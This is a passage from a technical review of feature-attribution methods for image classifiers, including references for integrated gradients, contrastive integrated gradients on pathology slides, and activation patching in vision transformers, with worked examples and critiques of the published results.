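They then had annotators who did not know the predicted class look for these features in 222 real images. Acetylcholine synapses did have brighter clefts than GABA and glutamate synapses, and glutamate synapses had larger vesicles than GABA synapses. The vesicle result assumes that vesicles from the same synapse are independent measurements. The generator had therefore not invented these differences. The check covered only three of the six transmitters, and it cannot show how much each feature contributes to the classifier's decisions. *QuAC* (Adjavon, Eckstein and colleagues, 2024) develops the method further and adds a synthetic dataset of protein clumps in cells, where the class differences are known in advance.

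Another way to reduce the dependence is to do without a generator. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) alters the photograph in small steps until the classifier's internal representation of it resembles that of a real image from another class. The altered photograph serves as the reference, and the steps form the path for integrated gradients. The reference stays close to the photograph and depends on the classifier by design. But the procedure does not check that the reference looks like a member of the other class, so it is closer to the altered microscope photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about.

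*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) instead replaces regions of the photograph with regions from real images of the other class until the predicted label changes. Each replacement must show the same part as the region it replaces, such as a head for a head. Using real images rules out invented features, but a magpie's head may fit badly on a crow photographed from another angle.

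### Groups of real images

In some applications the other class is the absence of something, and suitable references are plentiful. Forest, Porta and colleagues (2023), in *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI*, trained a classifier to distinguish cracked from undamaged patches of stone wall, then used attribution maps to outline the cracks. With the standard references, the scores spread over large areas around each crack. Using the mean of a sample of undamaged patches as the reference raised the F1 score of integrated gradients from 11.13% to 18.91%. F1 measures overlap with the true outline and is 100% for a perfect match.

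It is less clear why this helped. Cracks are dark, so some of the gain may come simply from no longer using a black reference. Joints and stains are in different places in each stone patch, so the mean of many patches is rather featureless and not a close counterfactual of any particular wall. A plain image of the same average colour would be a useful control, and might do nearly as well.

The maps still outlined the cracks poorly. The best attribution method, which averages over ten undamaged references, reached 38.1% after the masks were cleaned up, compared with 83.67% for a network trained on hand-drawn outlines. The classifier may explain some of the gap, since it missed 21% of the cracked test patches and could classify the others correctly without using every pixel of a crack.

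Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM* (2025), also compare an image with a group, but inside the network. Let $A_k$ be the map of activations in channel $k$ of the last convolutional layer, and let $z$ be the list of each channel's average for the image. If $\mu$ is the mean of these lists over the reference group and $S$ describes how they vary and correlate within the group, the channel weights and the final map are

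$$w = S^{-1}(z - \mu), \qquad M = \sum_k w_k A_k$$

A channel gets a large weight if the image differs from the group in that channel and the group's members vary little in it. For example, if the image is 2 above the mean in two uncorrelated channels whose spreads are 1 and 4, the weights are 2 and 0.5.

The reference group can be one other class, all other classes or the image's own class. Li and colleagues used the last option to compare misread zeros with ordinary zeros, and the maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray strokes. On chest X-rays, DiffCAM located pneumonia somewhat better than Grad-CAM (0.492 against 0.467 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and much better than integrated gradients (0.317). On ImageNet photographs, it performed about as well as LayerCAM, an older method that also uses activation maps.

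DiffCAM has no generator that could introduce errors, but it doesn't use the class probabilities either. The formula contains nothing from the final layer, which turns the channels into logits. Even if that layer doesn't use the first channel in the example, the channel still gets a weight of 2. The map shows how the network's features for this image differ from those of the group, and the prediction may depend on only some of those differences. This hardly matters for finding pneumonia, but it does matter to someone who wants to know why the classifier made a mistake.

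### Keeping the changes local

Recent counterfactual methods limit how much of the image may change. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) edits a compressed code of the image in two stages. The first stage changes the code for up to 25 steps or until the label flips, and sums the gradients from each step. The largest sums define a mask, and the second stage edits only inside it.

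In a test that turned zebras into sorrels (reddish-brown horses) and back, the mask raised the similarity between original and counterfactual from 0.74 to 0.95, and the label still flipped in 99 of 100 images. On portraits, the results were less realistic than those of most competing methods. *CLEAR* (2026) also aims to concentrate the edit in regions relevant to the target class and preserve the rest.

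Such counterfactuals would make good references because nearly all incidental differences disappear. However, the mask then limits which patches can score at all. If the first stage misses a region that the classifier uses, that region is the same in both images and scores zero.

### Evidence that both classes share

Crows and magpies both have black heads and strong beaks. A good magpie counterfactual of a crow leaves the head unchanged, so the head scores zero, even if covering it would make the classifier output "umbrella". Zero is the right answer to "Why a crow and not a magpie?", but it doesn't mean the classifier ignores the head.

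Shortcuts can go unnoticed for the same reason. If a classifier recognises both birds partly by the branches they sit on, the branches get no credit because they are in both images. An occlusion map could reveal the shortcut.

A shortcut that differs between the classes may or may not show up in the map, depending on how strongly the generator is penalized for distance. Suppose most crow photographs have snow, most magpie photographs have grass, and the classifier uses both the bird and the ground. With a strong penalty, the generator might reach "magpie" by changing only the bird, so the snow scores zero. With a weak penalty, it might also change the ground, so the snow gets credit. The classifier labels both counterfactuals "magpie", so we can't tell from its output which map is better. The closest reference is not necessarily the most useful one for finding shortcuts.

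## Tissue slides: healthy patches as the reference

Pathologists diagnose many cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Slides without a tumour are an obvious reference for a classifier that detects tumours, because most hospitals have plenty of them. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (CIG) takes its reference patches from such slides, so it needs no generator to produce counterfactuals. It also changes the quantity that the attribution scores add up to.

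### From a slide to a bag of patches

A scanned slide is too large for an ordinary image classifier. According to *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, a tissue section of about 1 cm² takes up hundreds of millions or even billions of pixels. Most systems process it in three steps:

1. Cut the slide into patches. There are typically more than 1,000 and often more than 10,000, as Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, report.
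2. Run each patch through a pretrained network, the encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers, its features.
3. Combine the features of all patches into one prediction, often through a weighted average whose weights the model also computes. These are the attention weights.

The training labels apply to whole slides, and nobody marks which patches contain the tumour. This set-up is called multiple instance learning, and the patches of one slide are called a bag. In the classic version, a bag is positive if at least one of its patches is positive.

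CIG explains only the third step, so its inputs are features rather than pixels. It therefore avoids painting over tissue with a solid colour. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that this creates artefacts that distort the scores. But CIG still needs a reference, and a list of zeros may have an unintended meaning for the classifier. The mean of the dataset is skewed towards the most common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide. CIG therefore uses patches from 30 slides of the opposite class, sampling the same number from each.

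The opposite class is healthy tissue only when the task is to detect a tumour. If the classifier distinguishes two types of lung cancer, the reference for one type consists of patches from the other.

These references are not close counterfactuals. The formula subtracts the reference from the slide feature by feature, so each slide patch must be paired with a reference patch, but the patches in a bag have no natural order. A patch of fat may be paired with one full of immune cells. If the classifier responds to that difference, the healthy fat gets a score, much like the snow behind the crow.

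### The squared logit distance

Write $S(x)$ for the list of logits that the classifier computes from a bag $x$, and $r$ for the reference bag. Ordinary integrated gradients divides up the change in one output. CIG applies the same procedure to the squared distance between the logits at a point on the path and those at the reference:

$$D(x) = \lVert S(x) - S(r) \rVert^2 = \sum_c \big(S_c(x) - S_c(r)\big)^2$$

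$$\mathrm{CIG}_i(x, r) = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i}\big(r + \alpha\,(x - r)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Since $D(r) = 0$, completeness means that the scores sum to $\lVert S(x) - S(r) \rVert^2$. The chain rule shows how this differs from ordinary integrated gradients:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i} = 2\sum_c \big(S_c - S_c(r)\big)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Each gradient is now weighted by how far its logit has moved from the reference. The weight starts at zero and usually grows along the path, so points near the actual slide count for more. This could help, because integrated gradients can get most of its score from points close to the reference.

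A model with one linear logit for "tumour" shows the effect of squaring. Give each patch a single feature $x_i$ with weight $w_i$, set the reference to zero, and let $z = \sum_i w_i x_i$ be the total change in the logit. At stage $\alpha$ the logit has moved by $\alpha z$, so

$$\mathrm{CIG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 2\,\alpha z\, w_i\, d\alpha = z\, w_i x_i$$

Integrated gradients would give $w_i x_i$. Here are three invented bags of three patches:

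| Bag | Integrated gradients | $z$ | CIG | Sum of CIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1, −2 | 3 | 12, 3, −6 | 9 |
| B | 1, −2, −3 | −4 | −4, 8, 12 | 16 |
| C | 5, −5, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In bag B, the only patch that supports "tumour" gets the only negative score. A positive score means the patch pushes the logit in the same direction as the whole bag does, and that direction may be away from the class of interest.

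In bag C, two patches have strong and opposite effects, and both score zero. This is a counterexample to the claim in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* that a feature gets a nonzero score if it differs from the reference and the logits depend on it. The original sensitivity axiom for integrated gradients is narrower. It covers only inputs that differ from the reference in one feature, and CIG satisfies it because of completeness. CIG also gives zero to features that the logits don't depend on, and gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function.

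With several logits, $D$ adds up the changes for all classes, so the scores don't belong to any one class. Suppose a patch raises both logits of a two-class model by 3. The class probabilities stay the same, but $D$ goes from 0 to 18. Squaring the change in the difference between the two logits would avoid this.

### A factor of α

The paper's proofs use two different derivatives. The proof of an upper bound on the scores differentiates with respect to the input $x_i$, which introduces a factor of $\alpha$ because a small change in $x_i$ moves the point $r + \alpha(x - r)$ by only $\alpha$ times as much. The completeness proof differentiates with respect to the point on the path, so it has no such factor.

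With the extra factor, the linear example gives $\tfrac{2}{3} z\, w_i x_i$, and the scores sum to $\tfrac{2}{3} z^2$ instead of $z^2$. Completeness therefore requires the version without it. But the published bound is then too small:

$$|\mathrm{CIG}_i| \le \tfrac{2}{3}\, L^2\, \lVert x - r \rVert\, |x_i - r_i|$$

Here $L$ is a limit on how fast the logits can change. With one feature, one logit $wx$ and a reference of zero, $L = |w|$ and the score is $w^2 x^2$, but the bound is only two thirds of that. Repeating the proof without the factor replaces $\tfrac{2}{3}$ with 1, and the bound then holds. The error is easy to fix and affects the experiments only if the code also contains the factor.

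### From feature scores to a heatmap

To get one number per patch for the heatmap, the researchers average the absolute values of the patch's feature scores, which discards both the signs and the total. A patch whose two features score 6 and −6 has no net effect but gets a 6 on the heatmap. Completeness therefore holds for the feature scores but not for the heatmap a pathologist would see.

Taking absolute values also removes the reversal in bag B, but it shows evidence for and against a tumour in the same colour. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues consider separating the two a requirement for slide heatmaps. Their version of integrated gradients keeps the signs when it adds up a patch's feature scores.

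For a single linear logit, the CIG heatmap is the integrated gradients heatmap multiplied by $|z|$. If the two look different on a real slide, the cause must be the network's curvature or the other logits.

### MIL-AIC and MIL-SIC

The researchers evaluated the heatmaps by adapting the information curves from *XRAI* to multiple instance learning (MIL). The test starts with a bag of patches from the opposite class instead of a blurred photograph, then replaces them with the slide's own patches, highest scores first. MIL-AIC tracks whether the predicted label is correct, and MIL-SIC tracks the probability of the correct class. A larger area under either curve is better.

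The horizontal axis is a sequence of 36 levels, of which 28 run from 1 to 500 patches and the other eight from 20% to 99% of the slide. For a slide with 10,000 patches, more than three quarters of the levels cover the first 5% of the tissue, so the area mostly measures how soon a small number of patches can change the label.

That suits the search for metastases, which can be tiny. *A generalized deep learning framework for whole-slide image segmentation and analysis* describes the smallest category in one such dataset as clusters of at most 0.2 mm or fewer than 200 cells. It suits other tasks less well. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to edit slides patch by patch towards another class. For one change in prostate growth pattern, the target probability passed 0.9 after they had edited about 1% of the tissue. When they turned normal tissue into tumour,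 the probability came close to 1 only after they had edited about 6% of the tissue for colon and 25% for kidney. When they edited head and neck tumours to look infected with human papillomavirus, the prediction changed only once they had edited 50% of the tissue.

The test also works only for tumour slides. A healthy slide would start as a bag of tumour patches, and its label would stay at "tumour" until nearly all of them were gone. The researchers therefore report no scores for healthy slides, which make up 80 of the 129 test slides in CAMELYON16, the metastasis dataset.

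### Results on three datasets

The experiments cover CAMELYON16, three types of kidney cancer (TCGA-RCC) and two types of lung cancer (TCGA-Lung). One classifier is CLAM, a widely used attention model, and the other is a small network with three fully connected layers and attention pooling (MLP). Integrated decision gradients (IDG) is a variant that concentrates on the part of the path where the decision changes. The table gives the areas for MIL-AIC:

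| Slides | Classifier | Random | Gradient | Integrated gradients | IDG | CIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer metastases | CLAM | 0.356 | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.737 | 0.950 |
| | MLP | – | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.850 | 0.965 |
| Kidney, clear cell | CLAM | 0.276 | 0.730 | 0.729 | 0.635 | 0.776 |
| | MLP | – | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.442 | 0.547 |
| Kidney, papillary | CLAM | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.196 | 0.204 |
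| | MLP | – | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.218 | 0.226 |
| Kidney, chromophobe | CLAM | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.209 |
| | MLP | – | 0.110 | 0.113 | 0.207 | 0.221 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | CLAM | 0.147 | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.261 | 0.312 |
| | MLP | – | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.302 | 0.281 |
| Lung squamous cell | CLAM | 0.200 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.424 | 0.603 |
| | MLP | – | 0.676 | 0.672 | 0.644 | 0.759 |

CIG came first in eleven of the twelve rows, and MIL-SIC gave much the same picture. Expected gradients, which averages over references, stayed within 0.005 of integrated gradients throughout. (The paper's text gives 0.759 for squamous cell cancer as CLAM's score, but its table lists that figure under the MLP.)

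Some of these wins are small. The scores for metastases with CLAM varied a lot from slide to slide (±0.166 for CIG and ±0.261 for integrated gradients), and the paper reports no significance test for the difference of 0.059 on 49 slides. With an encoder trained on pathology images, the lead shrank to 0.003 for CLAM. It disappeared for the MLP, because every method except IDG and random scoring got 0.986.

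The scores for papillary and chromophobe kidney cancer are low. If the levels are evenly spaced, an area of 0.20 means the label became correct only once 20% to 40% of the slide's own patches were in the bag. Even the best heatmap for these cancers did not single out a few patches that decide the label, and such patches may not exist.

### How much the healthy reference helps

The plain gradient, which uses no reference, was within 0.01 of integrated gradients in every row. So on this test, using a reference from the opposite class gave integrated gradients no visible advantage over the plain gradient.

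The researchers also ran CIG with other references on the metastasis slides. With CLAM, it scored 0.944 with zeros and 0.943 with the dataset mean, compared with 0.950 with healthy patches. CIG therefore keeps nearly all of its lead over integrated gradients (0.891) without the healthy patches. The heatmaps also looked only slightly different.

So the gain must come from the new formula, though not necessarily from squaring. The paper defines integrated gradients for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability, and CIG for logits. If the experiments followed those definitions, part of the gain may come from leaving out the softmax, which is flat in places. Running integrated gradients on the logit of the correct class would be a simple control.

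### When the explanation and the test share a reference

Both the scores and the test compare the slide with patches from the opposite class, so both can be misleading in the same way. According to *Head and Neck Cancer Detection in Digitized Whole-Slide Histology*, the two hospitals that supplied CAMELYON16 used different scanners. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate one scanner's colours with tumours. Patches with those colours differ from many of the healthy reference patches, so they score highly. Adding them to a healthy bag then moves the prediction towards "tumour", which counts as a success in the test. The heatmap correctly shows what influences the classifier, but it would mislead a pathologist who took it for a map of the tumour. This is a realistic concern because Innani and colleagues list sensitivity to scanner, stain and institution as a common weakness of gradient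 methods.

Like the scores, the test misses evidence that both classes share, because the healthy starting bag already contains any lymph node tissue the classifier needs.

A shared reference can also favour one method over another. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests that references from the training set might do even better if the test replaced parts of the photograph with another image, which is close to what MIL-AIC does. The measured effect here is small, a difference of 0.006 between healthy patches and zeros. This effect also cannot explain CIG's lead over integrated gradients, because both used the same reference bags.

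CAMELYON16 allowed a more independent check, because pathologists had outlined the metastases in every tumour slide. The researchers compared their heatmaps with these outlines only by eye, on selected slides. A measure of overlap would have been useful.

### Removing patches without a filler

Bags also allow a test without reference patches. A classifier that accepts bags of any size can run with some patches removed, so nothing has to replace them. Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024) add and remove chosen tissue regions in this way in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*. In metastasis detection, they found weaknesses that neither standard performance measures nor attention maps had revealed.

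Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues benchmarked seven methods by removing patches in steps of 1%, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and measuring the area between the two curves. They did this for 60 combinations of dataset, encoder and classifier. The simplest method, which runs the classifier on each patch alone and uses the output as the score, performed best overall, with an average rank of 1.8. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero averaged 2.8, while attention maps and simpler gradient scores ranked between 4.4 and 5.9. The benchmark did not include CIG.

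The insertion score without the blank image performs best, and it needs no healthy slides. The benchmark may be somewhat biased towards it, because removing patches in order from lowest to highest score eventually leaves only the top few in the bag, which is close to the situation the score measures.

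## Moving a patch's internal activations into a blank image

A slide classifier can need only a single patch of tissue, but a bird's eye on a blank image looks little like a bird. Covering the eye may also fail to show that it matters, because the model may still recognize the bird from its beak. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) introduces a method, CAAP, meant to avoid both problems. It runs a vision transformer on the whole photograph, then moves the values computed for one patch into the transformer's run on a blank image.

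### Tokens and the classification token

In a vision transformer, each patch's token is a list of numbers (768 in the common ViT-B model). As *All Tokens Matter* (2021) describes, the model also adds a classification token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. After the last layer, a linear function turns the classification token into the logits.

The classification token starts out the same for every image, so all its information about the photograph has to come from the patches. It arrives through attention. In each layer, token $i$ receives a weighted average of contributions $v_j$ from all the tokens:

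$$\tilde z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive, sum to 1 and depend on how well the two tokens match. Patch tokens exchange information in the same way, so after a few layers the token for a bird's eye can also contain information about the beak.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Activation patching copies some of them from a run on one input into a run on another. "Patching" here means replacing and is unrelated to image patches. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the example of a language model run on the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one component's activations from the first run into the second changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that component very likely carried the information about the landmark.

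### How CAAP works

1. Run the classifier on the photograph $x$ and on a white image $x_0$, and store every token's activations in every layer.
2. For patch $i$, take the block of 3 by 3 patches centred on it. From the first layer to about two thirds of the depth, use the photograph's activations for this block and the white image's activations for all other patches.
3. Compute the classification token afresh in every layer, so that it draws on this mixture. After the last of the chosen layers, update the tokens in the block as well.
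4. Read off the class probability. This is the patch's score, $A_i$.

Subtracting the white image's probability would turn the result into a two-reference score, $A_i - p_c(x_0)$. This would shift every score equally, so the ranking would stay the same, as with RISE, and the only benefit would be a map that is easier to read.

CAAP is similar to the insertion score $I_i$, which adds a patch's pixels to a blank image, but CAAP takes its activations from a run in which the rest of the photograph surrounded the patch. This also makes the blank image's filler less important. For example, adding white fur to a white image changes nothing, so pixel insertion gives it no credit, but CAAP still can because the fur's token has exchanged information with the rest of the animal. Izadi and colleagues tried black, white, average-coloured and noisy blanks and got similar results on the insertion and deletion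 tests.

### Neighbours, layers and a single pass

One token among roughly 200 blank ones often has too little effect on the output. Moving a single token gave the worst maps, and every version that included its neighbours did better. Izadi and colleagues add that nearby tokens absorb features from each other, so the evidence from one patch spreads over several tokens. But moving a block of tokens makes the map blurrier than its grid suggests, because if only one token in the photograph matters, all nine patches whose blocks contain it can get a high score.

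The choice of layers is a compromise. Izadi and colleagues measured the attention weights between patches of the same object, and between the object and its background. The weights within the object rose through the early layers and peaked around the middle, then fell as the weights from object to background rose. A token from the middle layers should therefore contain a lot of information about its object and not too much about the scene.

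Test results were also best when the moved layers ended at an intermediate depth, and a cutoff at two thirds (layer 16 of 24) came close to the best for all four models. The same 500 images were used both to try out cutoffs and to compare CAAP with other methods, which may make CAAP look better than it is. This risk seems small because the insertion results barely changed over a wide range of cutoffs.

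Izadi and colleagues score all the patches in a single pass, instead of one run per patch, by giving each patch its own classification token. Each token uses the photograph's activations for its own block and the white image's activations elsewhere, and it cannot draw on the other classification tokens. This works because the patch activations are already stored. It would not work with pixel masks, because each altered image changes all the tokens.

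The shortcut, as described, moves only the classification tokens forward, whereas the full algorithm also updates the block's tokens after the cutoff. The two would give identical maps only if the code handles that step separately. A further approximation treats the white image's contribution to attention as fixed. This cuts operations about tenfold, and it changed the difference between the insertion and deletion results by less than 1.2 points.

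### Results on ImageNet

The main measure is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, in percentage points, so higher is better. The table compares CAAP with two of the stronger competing methods. ViT-CX builds its map from patch embeddings and their effect on the output, and Libra IxG+ uses corrected gradients. The last column is pixel insertion with the same 3 by 3 blocks.

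| Model | CAAP | ViT-CX | Libra IxG+ | Pixel insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 30.75 | 22.79 | 19.22 | 13.88 |
| CLIP-L | 41.52 | 19.38 | 30.97 | 31.47 |
| DINOv2-L | 36.98 | 28.51 | 14.18 | 29.62 |
| DeiT3-L | 33.28 | 20.43 | 35.77 | 31.17 |

(For pixel insertion, the paper lists smaller differences, from 10.63 to 22.16, which don't match its own insertion and deletion columns. The figures here come from those columns.)

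CAAP did best on three of the four models but did worse than Libra IxG+ on DeiT3-L. That difference may not mean much, since CAAP scored 36.86 on the same model in a separate run with larger standard errors.

Pixel insertion is the more informative comparison because it isolates the effect of using activations. Activations added 17 points on ViT-L, 10 on CLIP-L and 7 on DINOv2-L, but only 2 on DeiT3-L. Pixel insertion was about as good as the better of the two rivals on CLIP-L and DINOv2-L, so a single patch in a blank image is sometimes more informative than the case for CAAP implies.

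On convolutional networks, the gain over simple methods nearly disappears. CAAP scored 49.24 on ResNet-50, compared with 47.45 for covering the block's pixels and 33.46 for inserting them. The insertion and deletion tests also have faults, so doing better on them is only moderate evidence that a map is right.

### What a token carries

By the middle layers, a token also carries information from other patches. Huang and Chang (2025) show this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a 12-layer vision transformer that they fine-tuned to count black shapes on an empty background. The model correctly counted two shapes in an image with a small square and a rectangle, and one in a second image with only the square.

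They then moved the square's token from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the count from 1 to 2, and moving the token the other way changed it from 2 to 1. Since the square is the same in both images, its token must have contained information about the rectangle. In the early layers, only the tokens at the rectangle's own location had this effect, and in the final layers only the classification token did.

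With three or four shapes, the effect appeared from about the seventh layer. CAAP's cutoff for a model of this depth is layer 8, so it moves activations from some layers in which a token already reflects other patches. But counting requires a model to combine information from the whole image, so the effect may be weaker in a model that recognises birds.

Other evidence suggests that tokens stay fairly closely tied to their location. According to *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), patch representations stay local through the deep layers, and only the last layer mixes them thoroughly. After that layer, a classifier given a single patch token instead of the classification token still got 75.75% of images right, averaged over the patches. This is a good reason to move activations from a layer well before the last.

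But some tokens stop corresponding to their location earlier. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that large, well-trained models use the tokens of some redundant patches to store information about the whole image, replacing some of the patch's own content. If CAAP moved such a token, a patch of empty sky could get a high score for "bird".

This might explain CAAP's weakest result, though that is a guess. On DINOv2-L, CAAP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 41% of images, against 52% for pixel insertion. The standard errors are about 4 points, so some of that gap could be chance. CAAP was ahead on the other three large models, for instance by 83% to 63% on DeiT3-L.

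The score is causal for the representation, since replacing those activations changes the output by that amount, but only loosely causal for the region of the photograph. In an invented example, a patch of grass next to a dog raises the probability of "dog" by 0.02 when its pixels go into the blank image, and by 0.40 when its activations do. Most of the 0.40 then comes from elsewhere in the photograph, presumably from the dog. Showing both the pixel and activation maps would give users a rough idea of how much each patch's score depends on its context. The comparison is rough because inserted pixels also alter the tokens of the blank patches, which CAAP holds fixed.

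The same mixing is also CAAP's main advantage. If a classifier needs both an eye and a beak, pixel insertion gives each a score of zero. But the eye's token may already contain information about the beak, so it can receive a nonzero score on its own. Removing the influence of other patches from the score would therefore also remove what CAAP was designed to capture. *SAP-ViT* (2026) instead trains a module that maps output tokens back to input patches, but presents the result only as an approximation.

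Like the insertion score, CAAP tests only whether a patch is sufficient. Nanda points out that finding the necessary activations requires the reverse swap, which here means moving activations from the white image into the photograph's run. The patched run is also out of distribution, because no real image produces nine tokens that encode a bird among tokens from a plain white image. Izadi and colleagues concede this but consider vision transformers robust to it.

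### Estimating the swap from gradients

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates the effect of such swaps from gradients. Let $h_i$ be the activations of patch $i$ in one layer. The first-order estimate for moving them into the blank image's run is

$$A_i - p_c(x_0) \approx \big(h_i(x) - h_i(x_0)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial h_i}(x_0)$$

This is the familiar link between occlusion and the gradient, applied to activations instead of pixels. Computing the attributions for all patches together takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

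The softmax alone can make the estimate very inaccurate. Suppose the blank image gives "bird" a probability of 0.001, and a patch's activations raise the "bird" logit by 7 without affecting the other logits. The probability rises by 0.52. But the slope of the probability with respect to the logit is only about 0.001 at the blank image, so the estimated rise is 7 × 0.001 = 0.007. Estimating the change in the logit instead would remove this error, but not errors that arise inside the network.

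Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in language models to the layers after the swap. They propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in activations, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output and $\hat\Delta$ is the first-order estimate. A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the "bird" example the value is 3.5, so the error may be much larger than the estimate. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate only to 0.031, so one correction isn't enough. Zhang and Wang therefore split large swaps into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this cut the error by up to 82% on a language model with 8 billion parameters.

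The plain estimate's accuracy depends on the model and on which activations are swapped. In Nanda's experiments with GPT-2 Small, a language model, it worked well for small activations, such as the output of a single attention head, but badly for the residual stream, which is a token's entire state between layers and is what CAAP moves. *AtP* (2024) identifies saturated attention as one cause of missed components, because the gradient is unreliable where the attention weights barely change.

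In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two robot-control models. The correlation was 0.946 in one and 0.089 in the other, so a good result in one network is little evidence of a good result in another.

A poor estimate can still be useful for ranking. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that estimates explained only 27% of the variance in exact effects on one task. Yet ranking connections by these estimates recovered the known mechanisms behind two of three tasks better than a slower search with exact swaps. In a GPT-2 experiment in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), only four components accounted for 80% of the error, which suggests measuring such components exactly and estimating the rest.

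None of these experiments used an image classifier. CAAP would gain little from the estimate anyway, because with its extra classification tokens the exact scores already take little compute.

### A basenji and a Siamese cat

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn attribution scores by training on swaps of many sizes. They mainly study language models, but include one photograph of a dog and a cat. A ViT-B model gives "basenji", a breed of dog, a logit of 8.14 and "Siamese cat" a logit of 7.59. The attribution scores are meant to explain this lead of 0.55.

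The reference is a pixelated copy of the image in which each of the 196 patches is filled with its average colour. A black image might favour one of the two classes, but on this copy their logits differ by at most 0.01, so nearly all of the dog class's lead comes from the detail that pixelation removes.

Each training step picks a random number $k$ and blends every patch token from the photograph with its counterpart from the reference:

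$$h_i^{*} = \alpha_i\, h_i(x) + (1 - \alpha_i)\, h_i(r)$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ lie between 0 and 1, add up to $k$ and increase with the patches' scores. The scores then change to favour "basenji" over "Siamese cat". After 2,000 steps, or about 30 seconds, the scores give a ranking that should work for any number of patches. Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of plain gradient descent would, on average, produce a version of integrated gradients.

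The dog's face and paws got the highest scores, and the cat's face and ears got the lowest. Restoring the top 2% of patches, about four of them, was enough to make "basenji" the top class. The method also outperformed the other methods on a measure of how well the top patches preserve the dog class's lead. Because it was trained for that objective on the same photograph, Arora and colleagues take the result only as a sign that the method carries over to vision transformers.

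Here the swap effectively happens at the input, before the tokens exchange any information, so each score belongs more clearly to its region than in CAAP. However, with the pixelated reference, a patch of smooth, evenly coloured fur hardly affects the scores even if the classifier relies on its colour, because the patch is almost identical to its own average.

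## Contrasting two classes instead of two inputs

The basenji scores compared two images and two classes at once. Comparing only the classes requires just one photograph and shows which parts of it favour, say, "husky" over "wolf". Any score based on a softmax probability already compares classes, because the probability of one class depends on the logits of all the others.

### The contrast inside a class probability

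Let $t$ be the class to explain. Differentiating the softmax with respect to pixel $j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_j} = p_t\left(\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x_j} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

The sum includes class $t$ itself. Taking that term out of the sum, and using the fact that the other probabilities add up to $1 - p_t$, gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_j} = p_t(1-p_t)\left[\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x_j} - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \frac{\partial S_s}{\partial x_j}\right], \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

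The weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1, so the bracket is the gradient of the target logit minus a weighted mean of the other logits' gradients, in which the most probable of the other classes has the largest weight. The bracket is also the gradient of the target class's log odds. The factor in front is the same for every pixel, so it scales the map without changing its pattern.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 3 for "husky", 2 for "wolf" and 0 for "cat". A patch with pointed ears adds 1 to both the husky and wolf logits, and a patch with blue eyes adds 1 only to the husky logit.

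| Covered patch | Husky logit | Husky probability | Odds of husky against wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.71 | 2.7 |
| Ears | 2 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| Eyes | 2 | 0.47 | 1 |

Both patches score 1 on the logit. On the probability, the eyes score 0.24 and the ears only 0.04, all of which is taken from the probability of "cat". The gradient shows the same difference. The weights are 0.88 for "wolf" and 0.12 for "cat", so the bracket is 1 for the eyes and 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 for the ears.

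### Logits or probabilities

The ears are evidence for a husky, so the logit score isn't wrong. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies from image to image. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that one could therefore give the logit gradients almost any pattern without changing any prediction.

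Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built such a case in *How to Probe* by adding the same vector to every class's weights in the final layer. They then explained one class in a grid of photographs from different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the photograph of that class. The share was 65.7% with one version of the layer and 11.9% with the other, although both versions made identical predictions.

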